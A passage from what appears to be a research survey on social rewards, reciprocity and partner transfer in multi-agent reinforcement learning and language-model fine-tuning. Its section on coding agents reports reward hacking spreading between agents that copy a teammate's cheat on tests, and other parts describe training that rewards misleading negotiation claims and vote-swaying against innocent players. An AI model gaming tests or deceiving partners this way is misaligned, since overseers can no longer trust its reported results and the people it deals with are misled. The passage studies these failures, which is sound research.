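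More training with this partner wouldn't help, because the agent is already maximising its reward. An inequity-averse agent could make the same mistake if it has trained only with cooperators, because it may have learned to cooperate without checking what its partner does. But its reward makes defecting against a defector worthwhile, so it would stop cooperating if it kept learning. Resuming an exploited agent's training therefore helps to show whether the fault is in its reward or only in its policy.

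Whether this outcome is a failure depends on what the designer wants. A designer who cares only about the total reward should prefer it to mutual defection, because the altruistic agent and the defector together get 5 per round instead of 2. Melting Pot's main score would favour defection, because the tested agent would get 1 by defecting and gets 0 by cooperating. However, an agent that always cooperates teaches a selfish learner to defect, since that learner gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating.

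### Reciprocity and its costs

The oldest remedy is to make cooperation depend on the partner's behaviour. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Pavlov, described earlier, is more forgiving because it cooperates again after a round of mutual defection. The table shows total task rewards over 100 rounds, assuming both begin by cooperating and nobody makes mistakes.

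| Agent's rule | Agent, against a defector | Defector | Agent, against a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | 500 | 300 |
| Pavlov | 50 | 300 | 300 |
| Tit for tat | 99 | 104 | 300 |
| Always defect | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Tit for tat gives up only 1 point against the defector but keeps all the benefits of cooperating with another tit-for-tat player. It also gives a selfish partner a reason to cooperate. If the partner values the next round at least two thirds as much as the current one, it can't do better than cooperating throughout.

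If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns exploiting each other and average 2.5 points per round instead of 3 until another mistake occurs. Two Pavlov players return to cooperating after a mistake, but a Pavlov player also cooperates with a permanent defector every other round. Neither rule helps in a single meeting, because the agent has no earlier move to respond to.

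A designer also has to make reciprocity worth learning. The agent with a weight of 0.7 gets a designed reward of 5.1 when both agents cooperate, 3.5 when it alone cooperates and 1.7 when both defect. Retaliating against a defector for one round therefore lowers its reward by 1.8. If the partner responds by cooperating from then on, the agent gains 1.6 per round, so two rounds more than make up for this loss if later rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. If the partner never changes, retaliation only reduces the agent's reward. Training with responsive partners could therefore teach this agent to retaliate when that works, but not to stop helping a permanent defector. The Reciprocators described earlier avoid this limit because they are rewarded directly for returning harm as well as help.

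### Random preferences and varied partners

In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Bowen Baker (2020) trained agents under social preferences that varied at random. Agents shared different amounts of reward with one another, and each was uncertain about who shared with whom. An agent's partner might or might not benefit from its success, so always cooperating would be wrong with some partners, as would always defecting. This gave agents a reason to judge partners by what they did.

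Baker reports that agents learned to return favours, respond to reputation and form teams. The method worked in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas and in more complex games where actions had delayed effects. The random preferences, unlike a fixed weight of 0.7, served mainly to vary the training. The aim was a policy that responded sensibly to different relationships rather than a reward that was right for all of them.

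A designer can also vary the partners. Du and colleagues describe agents that learn a good response to each of several types of partner, then use a new partner's past actions to decide which type it is. This works if the new partner resembles one of the types. An agent trained only with permanent cooperators and permanent defectors might trust a partner that cooperates for ten rounds and then defects in the last one. Adding that partner to the training group would address this case, but the agent might still trust a partner that defects after twenty rounds.

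### Better rewards or more varied training

Transfer to new partners may depend more on giving agents more varied experience than on finding a better social reward. If so, designers could generate new games and partners instead of refining the reward formula.

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) provide some of the best evidence for this view in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. They built programs that can generate billions of solvable cooperation tasks, including Overcooked kitchens, and trained agents with a single partner across many of them. The agents cooperated with people better than agents trained with competing methods. Training in many kitchens seems to have taught them general habits of cooperation that also worked with new partners. An agent that always trains with the same partner in the same kitchen can memorise a routine, but that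 routine is much less useful when the layout keeps changing.

Selfish agents can also learn to use information from strangers. In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2021) trained novices alongside experts in a game where agents had to visit goals in an unknown order. Visiting them in the wrong order brought a penalty, so following an expert led to fewer penalties than experimenting. Agents received no reward for helping, teaching or imitating.

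Most ordinary learners ignored the experts. Ndousse and colleagues explain that an agent that sees an expert succeed but receives no reward itself may learn nothing from it under the standard update. They therefore also trained the novices to predict their own next observations, which required learning how the experts moved. With this change and suitable training conditions, the novices learned to follow experts when doing so helped. In new environments with new experts, they did much better than agents that had trained alone or by imitation.

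Both results show that a policy can transfer to new partners without a special social reward, but neither involved a social dilemma. In Overcooked, both agents are rewarded for the same soup deliveries. An expert loses no reward when a novice follows it to the next goal. Varied training helped agents learn behaviour that their rewards already favoured.

Clean Up is harder to explain this way. Selfish agents in Melting Pot could practise for a billion steps, but only prosocial agents did significantly better than random play. This suggests that the reward mattered, but varied training might also have helped, because the selfish agents always trained with the same kind of selfish partners. With partners that cleaned only when others did, a selfish agent might have learned that cleaning increased its own reward.

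An experiment could separate the two explanations with four groups of agents in the same social dilemmas. Selfish agents would train either in one game with one set of partners, or across many games and partners. Agents with a fixed social reward would train in the same two ways. All four groups would need the same learning algorithm and number of training steps, and the researcher would have to choose the social reward's weight beforehand. The tests would use new games and new partners, including cooperators, defectors and agents that reciprocate.

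If the benefit comes from varied training, selfish agents with varied training should do about as well as agents that also have the social reward. If it comes from the social reward, that reward should help by about the same amount however varied the training is. The two could also depend on each other. For example, a social reward might make cleaning worth learning, while varied partners teach the agent when to stop cleaning for free-riders. Agents with both would then gain more than the sum of the separate benefits.

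Baker's random preferences vary both the agent's own reward and its partners' behaviour. To separate these effects, a researcher could train selfish agents among partners with random preferences, and compare them with agents whose own preferences also vary. None of the experiments above makes both comparisons. The Melting Pot contest showed that agents can do well among strangers by removing them, so the researcher would also need to report the partners' returns.

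## Social rewards in the training of language models

Most of the agents described so far start with no skills, and their policies work only in the game they trained in. A language model can already respond in some way to almost any situation described in words. A designer can therefore train it with a social reward in one game, describe a different game to it, and see how it acts without further training.

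### How a reward reaches the model

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then adjust its behaviour with further training, called fine-tuning. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model reads the rules of a game or the conversation so far and writes a move or a reply. A formula or a judge (usually another language model) scores this output, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

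Several experiments below use GRPO, a method that compares replies to the same prompt. Suppose the model writes four replies and they score 2, 4, 4 and 6. The average is 4, so training makes the last reply more likely and the first less likely. If all four score 6, the model learns nothing from that prompt, because the reward doesn't show which replies were better.

A designer who knows the payoffs, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, can write the social reward as a formula. Conversations have no payoff table, so the designer needs a judge to score how the model treats its partner, and the model may learn to get high scores from the judge instead of treating its partner well.

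### Moral rewards in matrix games

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, fine-tuned Gemma 2, a small model with 2 billion parameters, on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Instead of relying on people's ratings of the model's answers, they wrote moral principles into the reward as formulas. Their utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' payoffs. Their deontological reward penalises the model for breaking a rule, which is not to defect against a player who has just cooperated:

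$$R^{\text{deont}} = \begin{cases} -\xi & \text{if the model defects after the other player cooperated,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Another version adds this penalty to the model's own payoff.

The utilitarian reward gives both players' payoffs equal weight, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating always earns more reward than defecting, even against a player that always defects. The deontological reward is 0 for either move after the other player has defected, so on its own it neither encourages nor discourages retaliation.

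Adding the model's own payoff fills that gap. With a penalty of 3, defecting against a steady cooperator is worth 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 3 for cooperating. Defecting against a steady defector is still worth 1, and cooperating is worth 0. But this penalty, like the fixed weights in earlier experiments, is too small if all the payoffs double.

Tennant and colleagues found that a moral reward could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy from earlier training. They also tested the fine-tuned models on four other matrix games, in which a table gives the payoffs for each combination of moves. Some of the moral strategies carried over, but the utilitarian model cooperated whatever the other player had done. Swapping the labels for the two moves also caused failures.

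Always cooperating maximises the total payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but not in every game. Suppose a game pays each player 4 if both choose the move called "defect", 1 if both choose "cooperate", and nothing otherwise. With a partner that defects, a model that maximised the total would also defect, while a model that had learned only to cooperate would leave both players with nothing. Testing the two models on the Prisoner's Dilemma wouldn't distinguish them, because both would cooperate.

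These tests froze the model's policy, so they don't show whether the same reward formula would work in training on another game.

A follow-up by Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment*, proposed combining predefined rewards with learned reward models. *MoralReason* (2025) used moral dilemmas described in text instead of matrix games. After 150 steps of GRPO, a model rewarded for utilitarian reasoning scored 0.964 for agreement with that framework on dilemmas unlike those in training, up from about 0.21. The corresponding score for a model rewarded for deontological reasoning rose from about 0.21 to 0.657, and virtue ethics was harder to teach.

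These are large changes, but unlike cooperating in a social dilemma, agreeing with a moral framework in a written dilemma costs the model nothing.

### Training on worked examples

A designer can also train a model on examples of what an agent with the intended preference would do, instead of using a reward. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) chose a utility function, calculated the best action under it in simple economic games, and wrote out the reasoning and the choice as training examples. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-4o to reproduce these examples. Because the utility function is explicit, the designer can also estimate its parameters from the trained model's choices and compare them with the intended values.

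One version of the model learned from the choices of a purely selfish agent. The other learned from an agent that also asks what would happen if everyone did the same. The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull proposed this preference in 2013 and called it *homo moralis*. In its simplest form, for a player who chooses $x$ while the other chooses $y$, it is

$$U = (1-\kappa)\,\pi(x,y) + \kappa\,\pi(x,x),$$

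where $\pi$ is the player's own payoff and $\kappa$ is the weight on the moral question.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3, and defecting is worth $5(1-\kappa) + \kappa = 5 - 4\kappa$. The player therefore cooperates if $\kappa$ is at least 0.5. Against a defector, cooperating is worth $3\kappa$ and defecting is worth 1, so the threshold is 1/3. Both calculations use only the player's own payoffs, so the units of the other player's payoffs don't matter.

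Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o cooperated too much to fit the selfish preference and responded little to changes in the payoffs. After fine-tuning, the selfish and moral versions followed their intended preferences more consistently. When Lu and colleagues asked them about autonomous cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more people, both versions endorsed saving more lives. The selfish version was less willing to buy such a car when the passengers were family, while the moral version gave the same answer whoever was inside.

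The models also set prices for two competing sellers. When the prompt encouraged high prices, the original GPT-4o charged close to what a monopolist would, and the moral version charged the least of the three. When the prompt emphasised competition, the selfish version charged the competitive price and the moral version charged well below it.

The *homo moralis* formula doesn't explain that last result. If the two sellers are the only players, each earns most when both keep their prices high, so a seller who asks "what if we both did this?" should choose a price above the competitive one. The model may have learned a broader idea of morality that includes the customers. A designer might welcome that, but it would mean that the model had generalised the idea of acting morally rather than the utility function behind its examples.

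With supervised training, a model doesn't have to discover cooperation by trial and error, because the examples already contain the right choice. But someone has to calculate that choice, which is easy in a game with two moves and very hard in Clean Up or a long negotiation.

### Scoring a conversation one reply at a time

The outcome of a conversation may be a matter of judgement, and it is even harder to tell which remark produced it. *Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems using Sotopia, a simulator in which two language models play characters with private goals. For example, one character might want to borrow something that the other would rather keep. After each conversation, GPT-4o scores a character on seven measures, including how well it achieved its goal, maintained the relationship, gained new knowledge and kept its secrets.

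Yu and colleagues started with conversations between copies of GPT-4o. For each reply, a language model that could see the whole conversation estimated its contribution, $A_t$, as a number from 0 to 1. The reply's reward was this number multiplied by the overall score $G$:

$$r_t = G \cdot A_t.$$

Each reply's reward for the goal was the conversation's goal score multiplied by the reply's contribution, so a reply that contributed 2/3 in a conversation that scored 9 would get 6. Rewards for the relationship and knowledge were calculated the same way, and the three rewards were put on a common scale and averaged. A reward model learned to predict this average from the conversation up to that point and was used to train the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

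The contribution scores made a large difference. In the harder scenarios, a model trained only to imitate GPT-4o's conversations scored 6.76 for achieving its goals. Giving every reply the same reward lowered this to 5.61, while the full method raised it to 7.81. Letting the judge see the rest of the conversation before rating each reply also helped, since without it the trained model reached only 6.69.

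### Changing the judge or the partner

A model trained on one judge's scores could learn only that judge's preferences. Yu and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with other language models as judges, then with other language models as partners. The table shows how much higher the trained model scored on its goal than the model that had only learned to imitate. GPT-4o is the judge throughout the middle column, and the imitating model is the partner throughout the last column.

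| Language model | Gain with this partner | Gain with this judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.48 | 1.05 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.17 | 1.29 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.86 |

The gain was almost the same with every judge, but it depended heavily on the partner. It was largest with GPT-4o, perhaps because the training conversations came from that model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the gain almost disappeared, and the average over all seven qualities fell from 3.35 to 3.24.

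Yu and colleagues conclude, partly from human ratings, that the improvement doesn't come from reward hacking. But human ratings improved less than GPT-4o's ratings. An earlier method, Sotopia-π, scored 6.84 with GPT-4o and 5.41 with people. The new method scored 7.81 and 5.89, a gain of 0.97 with GPT-4o and 0.48 with people. Most of the difference between these gains came from the added rewards for relationships and knowledge, which raised the score from GPT-4o by 0.60 and the score from people by 0.09, compared with training on the goal alone. Language models used as judges may share preferences that people don't have, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement with people.

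The full method also made the model worse at keeping secrets, which was not part of the reward. Across all scenarios, the secret-keeping score, where 0 means no secret got out, fell from −0.09 for the imitating model to −0.61 for the fully trained one. Rewarding relationships and knowledge together with the goal caused the drop, and with one unequal set of weights the score fell to −1.31. Rewarding relationships alone or knowledge alone gave −0.03. The average over all seven qualities still rose from 3.55 to 3.94, so a designer who looked only at the average would have missed the problem.

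A judge's score for a quality it does measure can also reward the wrong behaviour. Yu and colleagues point out that a misleading claim may help a negotiator get a better deal. If the judge scores only whether the negotiator achieved its goal, training will reinforce the claim. Adding a score for the negotiator's relationship with its partner gives some protection, but only if the judge can tell that the partner would feel deceived.

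### Separate rewards for reading and influencing others

Social deduction games allow a firmer check than a judge's opinion, because the program records each player's hidden role. In Werewolf, villagers try to work out from discussion which players are werewolves and vote them out. In Avalon, players vote on who should go on missions, and a hidden group of evil players tries to make the missions fail.

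Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, first tried the simplest reward, which was 1 if the model's side won and 0 otherwise. It didn't reliably work. In Werewolf, average reward rose to about 0.88 during training but fell to about 0.38 by the end. A win depends on everything the players say over a whole game, so this reward gives little information about which remark helped.

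In Avalon, only the Assassin, an evil player, improved clearly and steadily with this reward. If the missions succeed, the Assassin can still win by identifying Merlin, a good player who knows who is evil, so the outcome depends largely on one inference. The trained Assassin often gave only short, agreeable replies until that final guess.

Zhang and colleagues then rewarded particular skills. To train social reading, they gave models part of a game's transcript and rewarded them for working out the hidden roles. In Avalon, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy rose from about 55% to 78%, and the other three models with completed runs also improved. Zhang and colleagues describe a fifth model's curve as a placeholder for an unfinished run.

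In one study that trained models to influence other players in Avalon, those players voted on a proposed team twice, before and after reading the model's message. The reward depended on the final decision and on how many votes had moved in the intended direction. If one of four players supports a team beforehand and three do afterwards, the message has shifted half the group. Comparing the two votes separates the effect of the message from what the players would have done anyway. The rate of getting the intended decision rose by 11% to 21% across five models.

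In Werewolf, the results of influence training were less consistent and depended strongly on which model was trained. Each model played the Minion, who knows who the werewolf is and tries to get someone else voted out. Training raised one model's success at directing votes to its chosen target by about 29%, but another's by only 2%.

The reward for reading is hard to earn without getting the roles right. The reward for influence, like the one Jaques and colleagues gave agents in Clean Up, doesn't depend on whether those influenced are better off. For the Minion, the best messages turn the group against an innocent player. This is part of the game, but a model trained to sway votes could use the same skill elsewhere. People who rated the trained models also found them more persuasive.

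Trying to influence others can backfire even when the model is on the good side. In a test without training, Zhang and colleagues gave extra instructions to models playing the good side in Werewolf. Telling a 4-billion-parameter model to plan how to influence other players cut its win rate from 21% to 12%. Telling it to also track the players' hidden roles raised the rate to 34%. A player who persuades the group without knowing whom to accuse can get an ally voted out.

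Zhang and colleagues finally combined both rewards in complete games, with one model controlling every player on a side. Its win rate against pretrained models rose from about 25% to almost 100% in six-player Werewolf, and from about 10% to 95% in nine-player games. The model got much better at the game, but these results don't show that it would work well with unfamiliar teammates, because its teammates were copies of itself.

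### From matrix games to open-ended work

The prompt for a matrix game usually lists the moves and payoffs, so the model only has to pick a move, but real work rarely comes with such a list. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) show that wording alone can change what a model does. They tested nine language models, without training them for the purpose, on repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas and public goods games. Some prompts were neutral, while others told a story in which cooperating was the ethical choice.

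In one story, two companies each decide whether to train a model on data that violates users' privacy. If neither does, each gets 50 users. If only one does, it gets 75 and the other gets 25. If both do, a scandal shrinks the market and each gets 30. These payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma, since 75 > 50 > 30 > 25.

GPT-4o cooperated about 20% of the time when given neutral prompts and 68% when given the stories. Qwen3-235B never cooperated when given neutral prompts and cooperated 8% of the time when given the stories. Across the nine models, the cooperation rate with the stories ranged from 7.9% to 76.3%, and it varied with the game, the particular story and the opponent. A model's choices in a bare matrix game therefore poorly predict what it will do when the incentives are similar but the wording is different.

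These models are from 2025 or earlier, and they had no social reward for the game. Fine-tuning might make their behaviour more consistent, but testing them on other matrix games can't establish that. Tennant and colleagues showed partial transfer between matrix games. Lu and colleagues went beyond matrix games to written dilemmas and simulated pricing, although the moral seller's low prices didn't follow from its utility function. Yu and colleagues tested conversations with new partners in the same simulator that supplied the training data.

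These experiments don't show whether social rewards transfer to open-ended work, because none of them tested a model trained on a social reward in a long project with people or other models. In such a project, nobody has listed the choices, and cooperation could mean reporting a mistake or doing a tedious job. The low scores in the Concordia contest suggest that even short, scripted negotiations can be hard for agents built on a small model.

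### When reward hacking spreads

Open-ended work also exposes a model to the behavior of other agents. Two studies of coding agents found that reward hacking can spread from one agent to others.

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) started with models that had learned to exploit their reward during reinforcement learning. Other agents that worked from these models' output, including agents built on stronger models, sometimes adopted the same strategy. In some groups, the strategy persisted after the original agent left. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) did no further training. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone often cheated after seeing a teammate do it, especially if the system had accepted the teammate's work.

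Rejecting the cheat reduced copying but didn't stop it. Warnings from honest agents helped, and Hu and colleagues found that code review did too, although reviewers sometimes rejected genuine solutions. One model that Vaid tested never copied a teammate's cheat. Hu and colleagues found a model from a different developer that almost never copied, but earlier models from the developer of Vaid's resistant model copied far more often. Resistance may therefore depend on the model version and the setting.

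These agents were exploiting a reward for passing tests, not a social reward. But the results matter for partner transfer, because a model can behave well whenever it is tested alone and still behave badly in a group. Testing it with unfamiliar partners that only defect or take apples would not reveal this weakness. A designer would also need to include partners that have found a way to cheat, and check whether the trained model copies them, ignores them or warns the others.

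A model rewarded for good relationships might go along with a teammate's cheating, while one rewarded for the group's real success might object. Neither study trained models on social rewards like these, so the evidence doesn't show which effect would be stronger.

### Changing the rules instead of the model

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue for an alternative to training models to be cooperative, because such training relies on every developer or user choosing to do it, and pressure to maximise individual payoffs may undo its effect. In their experiments, recent language models consistently defected in one-shot social dilemmas, whereas Lu and colleagues had found GPT-4o too cooperative. A designer therefore can't assume that a new model will start with the same tendencies as an old one.

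Tewolde and colleagues instead change the game so that even a selfish player has a reason to cooperate. They compare four kinds of rule:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again and remember what happened.
- **Reputation:** players change partners but can see how each new partner has behaved.
- **Mediation:** players can let a third party choose for them, according to a plan that everyone knows in advance.
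- **Contracts:** players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. Under a contract that makes a lone defector transfer 1.5 to its partner, defecting against a cooperator gives 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, less than the 2 for cooperating. Cooperating with a defector gives 1.5, more than the 1 for defecting. A selfish player therefore does best by cooperating, whatever the other player does. The transfer comes out of the defector's own reward, unlike the rewards given in LIO.

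A mediator can get the same result without payments if it cooperates for both players when both delegate to it, and defects for a player who delegates alone. If the other player has delegated, delegating gives 2 and refusing gives at most 1. If the other player hasn't, delegating is the same as defecting. A selfish player therefore never does worse by delegating.

Repetition relies on reciprocity, as tit for tat does, so it works only if the players are likely enough to meet again. Tewolde and colleagues prove that if every player does better in some outcome than in an equilibrium of the original game, that outcome can be an equilibrium under each of the four rules, though the players may not find it.

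They tested six language models in every combination across four social dilemmas. Contracts and mediation produced the most cooperation between capable models. Cooperation based on repetition fell sharply when partners varied, as they do in partner transfer. They also simulated populations in which models that earned more became more common. Under the cooperation rules, this selection increased cooperation because cooperating earned more.

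This is a serious argument against relying on trained preferences alone, because a social reward that makes a model give up its own payoff puts it at a disadvantage among selfish models. A good contract avoids this problem by making cooperation serve each model's own interest. But such rules need someone to enforce the payments, run a mediator that all sides trust, or keep honest records, and a developer who controls only one model can't make others sign a contract.

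The experiments also used small games in which everyone can see who cooperated. In open-ended work, a contract that pays for cooperation needs a definition of it and a way to check that it happened. If the payment depends on passing a test, an agent can try to cheat on the test, as the coding agents did. Contracts protect only those who sign them. Two sellers could use one to keep prices high at their customers' expense, much as the bidders in Kolumbus and colleagues' auctions colluded against the seller.
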